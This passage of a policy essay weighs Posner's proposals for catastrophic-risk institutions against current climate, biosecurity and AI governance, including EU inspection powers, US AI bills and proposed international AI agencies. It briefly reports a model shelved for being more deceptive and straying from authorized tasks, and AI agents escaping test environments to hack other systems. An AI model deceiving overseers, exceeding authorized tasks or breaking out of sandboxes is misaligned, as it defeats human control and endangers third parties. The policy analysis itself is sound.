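Two proposals on the Institute for Law & AI's website resemble the risk centre, though they may not have come from Posner. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, argues that cost-benefit analysis has largely neglected catastrophic risks for procedural reasons, so reforming institutions matters more than refining the method. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, proposes amending the White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis and requiring agencies to report on catastrophic risks. Both proposals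 would spread the centre's work across the existing government.

### Assessing catastrophic risks today

US law now assigns part of the centre's job to existing agencies. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks and report to Congress every ten years. To help them do this, RAND (2024) assessed six risks: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. The list includes AI, which Posner had put aside, but omits particle accelerators.

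A report every ten years is a poor substitute for a permanent centre. It may be enough for supervolcanoes, whose danger hardly changes in a decade, but an assessment of frontier AI can be out of date within months.

In practice AI companies do much of the testing themselves, as Brookhaven did. One recent case went better than Posner would have expected. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

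So a developer with a lot of money at stake can still decide against its own interest. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what to do about the results, and it could relax the standard next time. An outside assessor would be most useful when a company passes its own model, because the pass could come from either a sound test or a biased one.

### Powers to stop AI

The European Union has come closest to giving a public body the review board's power over AI. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market since 2 August 2026. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

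These powers mainly concern products, while Posner's board would have judged research. The difference already matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In December 2026 Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. Some lawyers argue that the EU law exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market but do little about a dangerous experiment with it.

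*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This resembles the review board's permission, but it comes after the company has built the model.

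The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closer to Posner's idea of controlling research itself. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and by then companies might have trained several more generations of models.

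## International agencies and limits on access to dangerous science

An American review board could forbid a dangerous experiment in New York but not one in Geneva or Beijing. Posner therefore proposed two international agencies, one for the environment and one for biological weapons. Both would have to overcome free riding. A country that takes precautions against a global risk pays the full cost, but other countries share the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act. Hahn applied this reasoning to greenhouse gases in the Harvard Environmental Law Review and concluded that limiting global emissions would eventually require widespread cooperation.

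### Why asteroids are easier than the climate

Posner did not expect free riding to prevent an asteroid defence. According to Stone's summary of pages 127 to 129 of the book, only the United States then had the technology to build one, and it might cost just a few billion dollars over several years. Other countries might also contribute because asteroids threaten them all about equally, since a large country is more likely to be hit but a small one would suffer more damage.

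Posner's own figures support him. He put the expected cost of a large strike at $12 billion a year, and about one person in twenty is American, so the United States' share was roughly $600 million. A defence costing $3 billion over ten years would take $300 million a year. If it removed more than half the danger, the United States would gain more than it spent, even counting only American losses and with no other country contributing.

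An article from the Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, contrasts asteroid defence with climate change using terms the economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced in the 1980s. Asteroid defence is a "best-shot" good because one successful interception protects everybody, while cutting greenhouse gases is a "summation" good because the result depends on the combined efforts of all countries.

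Later events supported Posner's position on asteroids. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The mission cost roughly $325 million, and NASA went ahead without waiting for a cost-sharing treaty. It may be harder to settle who decides when to use such a defence. Jonathan Wiener, reviewing the book in 2005 for the Journal of Policy Analysis and Management, warned that trying to deflect an asteroid could worsen the collision or break the asteroid into many smaller ones. Too weak a push could also move the point of impact from one country to another.

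### An international EPA and a tax on emissions

When Posner wrote, the main climate treaty was the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions limits for industrial countries. The United States never ratified it. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Posner called the treaty "either too much or too little". If warming stayed gradual, he expected science to produce cheap clean fuels before serious damage occurred, without government prodding. If warming might be abrupt, he considered a treaty without the United States too weak.

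Posner proposed an international EPA under the United Nations (p. 216). Joseph St. Cyr, reviewing the book in the *Natural Resources Journal* (2006), expected the agency to enforce standards set by treaties. A critic quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) mentioned a modified Kyoto Protocol. St. Cyr liked the idea of the agency but wondered how it would fit in with UN bodies that already handle risks in their own fields, such as the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

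Posner also wanted a heavy tax on emissions, chiefly to force new technology (pp. 155 to 165). In the short run people have few alternatives to petrol and coal, so they keep buying nearly as much and the tax does little to distort their choices. Over decades, the higher price gives companies a strong reason to develop clean fuels and ways of capturing carbon dioxide. In a later blog post, Posner (2009) preferred a tax to a cap-and-trade system, in which companies trade a limited number of permits to emit. He claimed that a tax would stimulate more research, but not that it would necessarily cut emissions more. On the Becker-Posner Blog (2004), which he wrote with the economist Gary Becker, he had argued that American firms in particular should pay because the United States led the world in technology.

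This suggests a way around free riding. Cutting emissions requires every country to take part, but one country can invent a fuel cheaper than coal, and the rest will then adopt it to save money. Something similar happened with solar power. Electricity from new solar farms became about 85 percent cheaper between 2010 and 2020, and many countries now build them because they are cheap. But German subsidies and Chinese factories caused much of that drop, and Congress never passed a carbon tax. Posner dismissed nuclear power as politically infeasible, and the reviewer for Mises Daily had already doubted that voters would like his taxes any better.

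Parson judged Posner's emissions tax "approximately right" but found almost nothing specific in the proposal. Posner did not say how high the tax should be or how it should change over time, and he ignored a large literature on what emission cuts would cost. Estimates of the cost of holding carbon dioxide at twice its preindustrial level ranged from a few tenths of a percent of future output to a few percent, and the right tax depends on the actual cost. Parson would have phased the tax in gradually, with a credible promise of later increases, so that companies would not have to scrap working plants early.

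Posner's calculation for climate change does not supply the missing rate. He supposed that abrupt warming would permanently cut output by a fifth, a loss to the United States of $67 trillion in present value. From this and the roughly $2 billion the country spent each year, he inferred an annual probability of 1 in 39,000, misstated in the book as 1 in 388,000 because of an arithmetic error. Parson added $3 billion of spending on energy technology that Posner had missed, and placed the disaster a few decades in the future. These changes raised the implied probability to about 1 in 10,000 a year, within the range Parson thought the evidence supported. On those numbers, the country might already have been spending about the right amount, or as little as a tenth of it.

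Stone doubted that the world needed a new agency. In 2002 California passed a law to limit greenhouse gases from cars, beginning with 2009 models. Californians bought about a tenth of the new cars sold in the United States, so manufacturers might build every car to the state's standard, and the rest of the world might end up with the same standard. Stone thought that if manufacturers made two versions instead, federal law would do more than an agency that could not punish the United States for ignoring it.

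He was partly right about California, since in 2010 the federal government adopted national car standards close to the state's. But cars are too small a part of the problem. Stone wrote that they produce 27 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, but the figure in his source covers all transportation, and only in the United States. A Californian car standard could not cut emissions from coal-fired power stations in India. Domestic law can also be as fragile as a treaty. In 2025 Congress revoked the federal permission on which California's newer car standards depended.

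Stone's point about enforcement is stronger. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets and face no fines for missing them. The United States has left the agreement twice. Still, a treaty can discourage free riding without a world police force. Wiener cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as a success of collective action. Its members agreed not to trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave those countries a reason to join.

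### A body to police biology

Protection against bioterrorism depends on the least careful laboratory in the world, because a germ from it can infect people everywhere. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a "weakest-link" good. Strict American rules achieve little if another country has none, and Posner feared that such rules might even encourage other countries to take up the research (p. 186).

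In one of Posner's examples, Australian biologists accidentally produced a lethal virus while trying to make a contraceptive vaccine to control mice. A team at St. Louis University followed their method and made an even deadlier one. Both teams published their work, and Posner thought this had given bioterrorists a blueprint for altering a virus that infects people (pp. 78 to 80). Stopping such work entirely would also be dangerous, since the scientists who learn to alter germs are often the ones who develop vaccines.

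Posner's bioweapons agency would set standards and verify that countries met them (pp. 219 and 220). The standards would cover laboratory security, access to lethal germs and to the training needed to make weapons from them, and the publication of research. The agency would also help countries investigate and catch bioterrorists, as well as scientists who ignored the precautions. According to St. Cyr, Posner considered placing the agency in the World Health Organization but offered Interpol, which links national police forces, as an alternative.

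Governments had just failed to agree on a more modest measure, inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention, which bans biological weapons, came into force in 1975 without any inspectors. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* recounts how a panel of government experts concluded in the early 1990s that declarations and on-site inspections could deter violations. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1997, and the chairman proposed a compromise text in April 2001. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. A government that refuses to admit inspectors to its laboratories is unlikely to let an international agency decide what its scientists may publish.

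When the country with the weakest safeguards is poor but willing to improve them, funding may work better than inspection. Starting in the 1990s, the United States paid to secure laboratories in the former Soviet Union, which was in its own interest because a germ stolen there could have killed Americans.

Reviewers disagree about how far Posner wanted to restrict foreign students. The Complete Review quotes his phrase "restriction on advanced study of science by foreigners", and WBUR described him as open to limiting what they study. Stone, citing pages 222 and 223, reports that Posner rejected a complete ban because the students would go elsewhere and the ban could weaken American universities and damage foreign relations. On Stone's reading, Posner was content with existing rules that limited access to the most lethal germs. St. Cyr describes a position in between, with limits for some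 students who meet set risk criteria. Stone's account is probably the most reliable because it gives Posner's reasons.

Even selective limits conflict with the principle that all knowledge and research must be open to all students and faculty. Harvard Magazine's *Bioterrorism and the University* (2003) reports that Harvard, MIT and many other research universities hold this principle and refuse classified work because of it. Nationality is also a crude test of danger. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an American microbiologist at an Army laboratory. A restriction based on nationality would not have stopped him, but it might have excluded a foreign scientist working on a vaccine.

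### Liberty and security

Posner thought punishment alone did not deter terrorists enough, so he wanted criminal law to put more weight on preventing attacks (p. 226), which means finding plotters early. He defended the wider powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, which made it easier to monitor email and use secret warrants. The Mises Daily reviewer reports that Posner thought people might have to "learn to live with" comprehensive surveillance.

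Posner would not rule out torture or punishing the families of terrorists. Terrorists who are willing to die may still care what happens to their relatives, and relatives who fear punishment may try to stop them. Posner pointed out that the sanctions on Iraq and the bombing of German and Japanese cities had also killed innocent people (p. 235), but those examples don't show that governments were right to harm them. Stone cites the legal scholar Daryl Levinson, who objects that liberal morality holds individuals responsible, not groups.

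Posner described civil liberties as "the point of balance between security and liberty, with neither entitled to priority" (p. 228). On this view, the balance should shift as the danger grows. He argued that Americans had more liberty than ever before and could lose some without political disaster, and that the Patriot Act was mild compared with the anti-communist measures of the 1950s. He also thought that precautions could protect liberty. Before the September 11 attacks, the American Civil Liberties Union had opposed screening airline passengers who had travelled to countries that sponsored terrorism. Such screening might have prevented the attacks and the restrictions that followed (p. 242).

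Parson accepted that a catastrophic attack would reduce liberty far more than the precautions then under discussion. But he thought Posner saw only one side's faults, accusing civil libertarians of ignorance and special pleading without asking whether security officials could be trusted to respect liberty. Posner also left the loss of liberty out of his account of what the country was already giving up to prevent bioterrorism.

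A fair decision depends on knowing which measures work, but officials cannot discuss this fully in public without helping terrorists. The process would therefore have to be partly secret, and people would still have to trust it. Parson saw no obvious way to achieve this.

American surveillance law shows how hard it is to oversee secret programmes. A secret court approves some intelligence programmes, usually after hearing only the government's side. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the court had let the agency collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. A federal oversight board with access to classified files reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Such a board partly answers Parson, because it lets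 outsiders read classified files and publish their findings, but this one examined the programme only after the leak.

### Is frontier AI more like a collider or a germ?

Parson wrote that a government can stop a collider by withholding public money, but that biological research is harder to stop because it is cheap, widely dispersed and closely tied to medicine. He thought it nearly impossible to control the relevant knowledge, which leaves restrictions on people, including rules about who may work in a laboratory and whom the police may watch.

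Training a frontier AI model is more like building a collider. Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. RHIC cost $600 million to build. Training takes huge numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could look for it without reading anyone's email. The main difference from a collider is that most of the funding is private.

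A trained model can spread more like a germ. Its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are a computer file, so if the developer publishes them, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. The best downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only months, and users can remove many safeguards with a little further training. Running a large model still takes costly hardware, but better methods keep lowering the price of a given level of ability.

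The best time for an agency to act is therefore before a dangerous model is released, while it is stored in only a few data centres. Once its weights are public, governments have to watch the people who might misuse it, which brings back the problem of secrecy and trust.

### Proposals for an international AI agency

The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United Nations already has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to assess evidence.

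Other proposals are closer to Posner's agencies. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested an authority for the most powerful AI systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a body that would certify whether each country regulates AI to an international standard.

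| Body or proposal | Inspection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's international EPA | Would monitor compliance with treaties | Would enforce treaty standards, by means that reviewers do not describe |
| Posner's bioweapons agency | Would verify compliance with laboratory standards | Would coordinate investigation and arrests |
| Manchester Compact | Seeks independent checks | No agreed powers yet |
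| UN scientific panel | None | None |
| OpenAI proposal | Would inspect systems and require audits | Could restrict deployment |
| Trager and colleagues | Would check how countries regulate AI | Members would restrict trade with uncertified countries |

The Manchester Compact could gain real powers if governments let outsiders run the independent checks and agreed on the consequences of failing them. The G20 is a sensible place to try this, since it includes both the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. But its declarations do not bind its members, and a compact that lacked either country would have the same weakness Posner saw in the Kyoto Protocol.

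The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself, and North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and went on to build nuclear weapons. An AI agency on the same model would be weakest against the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because both can veto action by the Council. The trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose avoid the veto. They would work well against a small country that needs foreign chips and customers, but much less well against China or the United States, because their trading partners would also suffer.
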